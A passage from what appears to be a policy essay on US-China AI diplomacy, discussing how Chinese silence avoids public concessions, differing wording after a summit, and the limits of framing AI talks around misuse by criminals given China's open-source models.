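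Xi's government sometimes avoids these clashes by saying nothing. After the May summit, the White House announced that Xi had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting also kept the term "artificial intelligence", although the White House announced that both countries would say "super intelligence".

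If Xi says nothing publicly, he doesn't have to defend a concession. But American critics can then say that there was no agreement, and Chinese officials have no public instruction to follow. These drawbacks matter little for a general principle, but a training cap would need public rules or at least clear orders to companies, and inspectors would be difficult to hide.

The two governments might do better to describe a common danger, since neither leader would then have to claim a victory over the other. In May Bessent said that AI talks should keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists, and China uses similar language about preventing misuse. But this justification does not explain why either government should limit its own models. It also creates a particular problem for China, because Xi promotes open-source AI, and criminals can download an open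 model as easily as anyone else. Even a limit aimed only at criminals could therefore require China to restrict some of its most popular AI exports.
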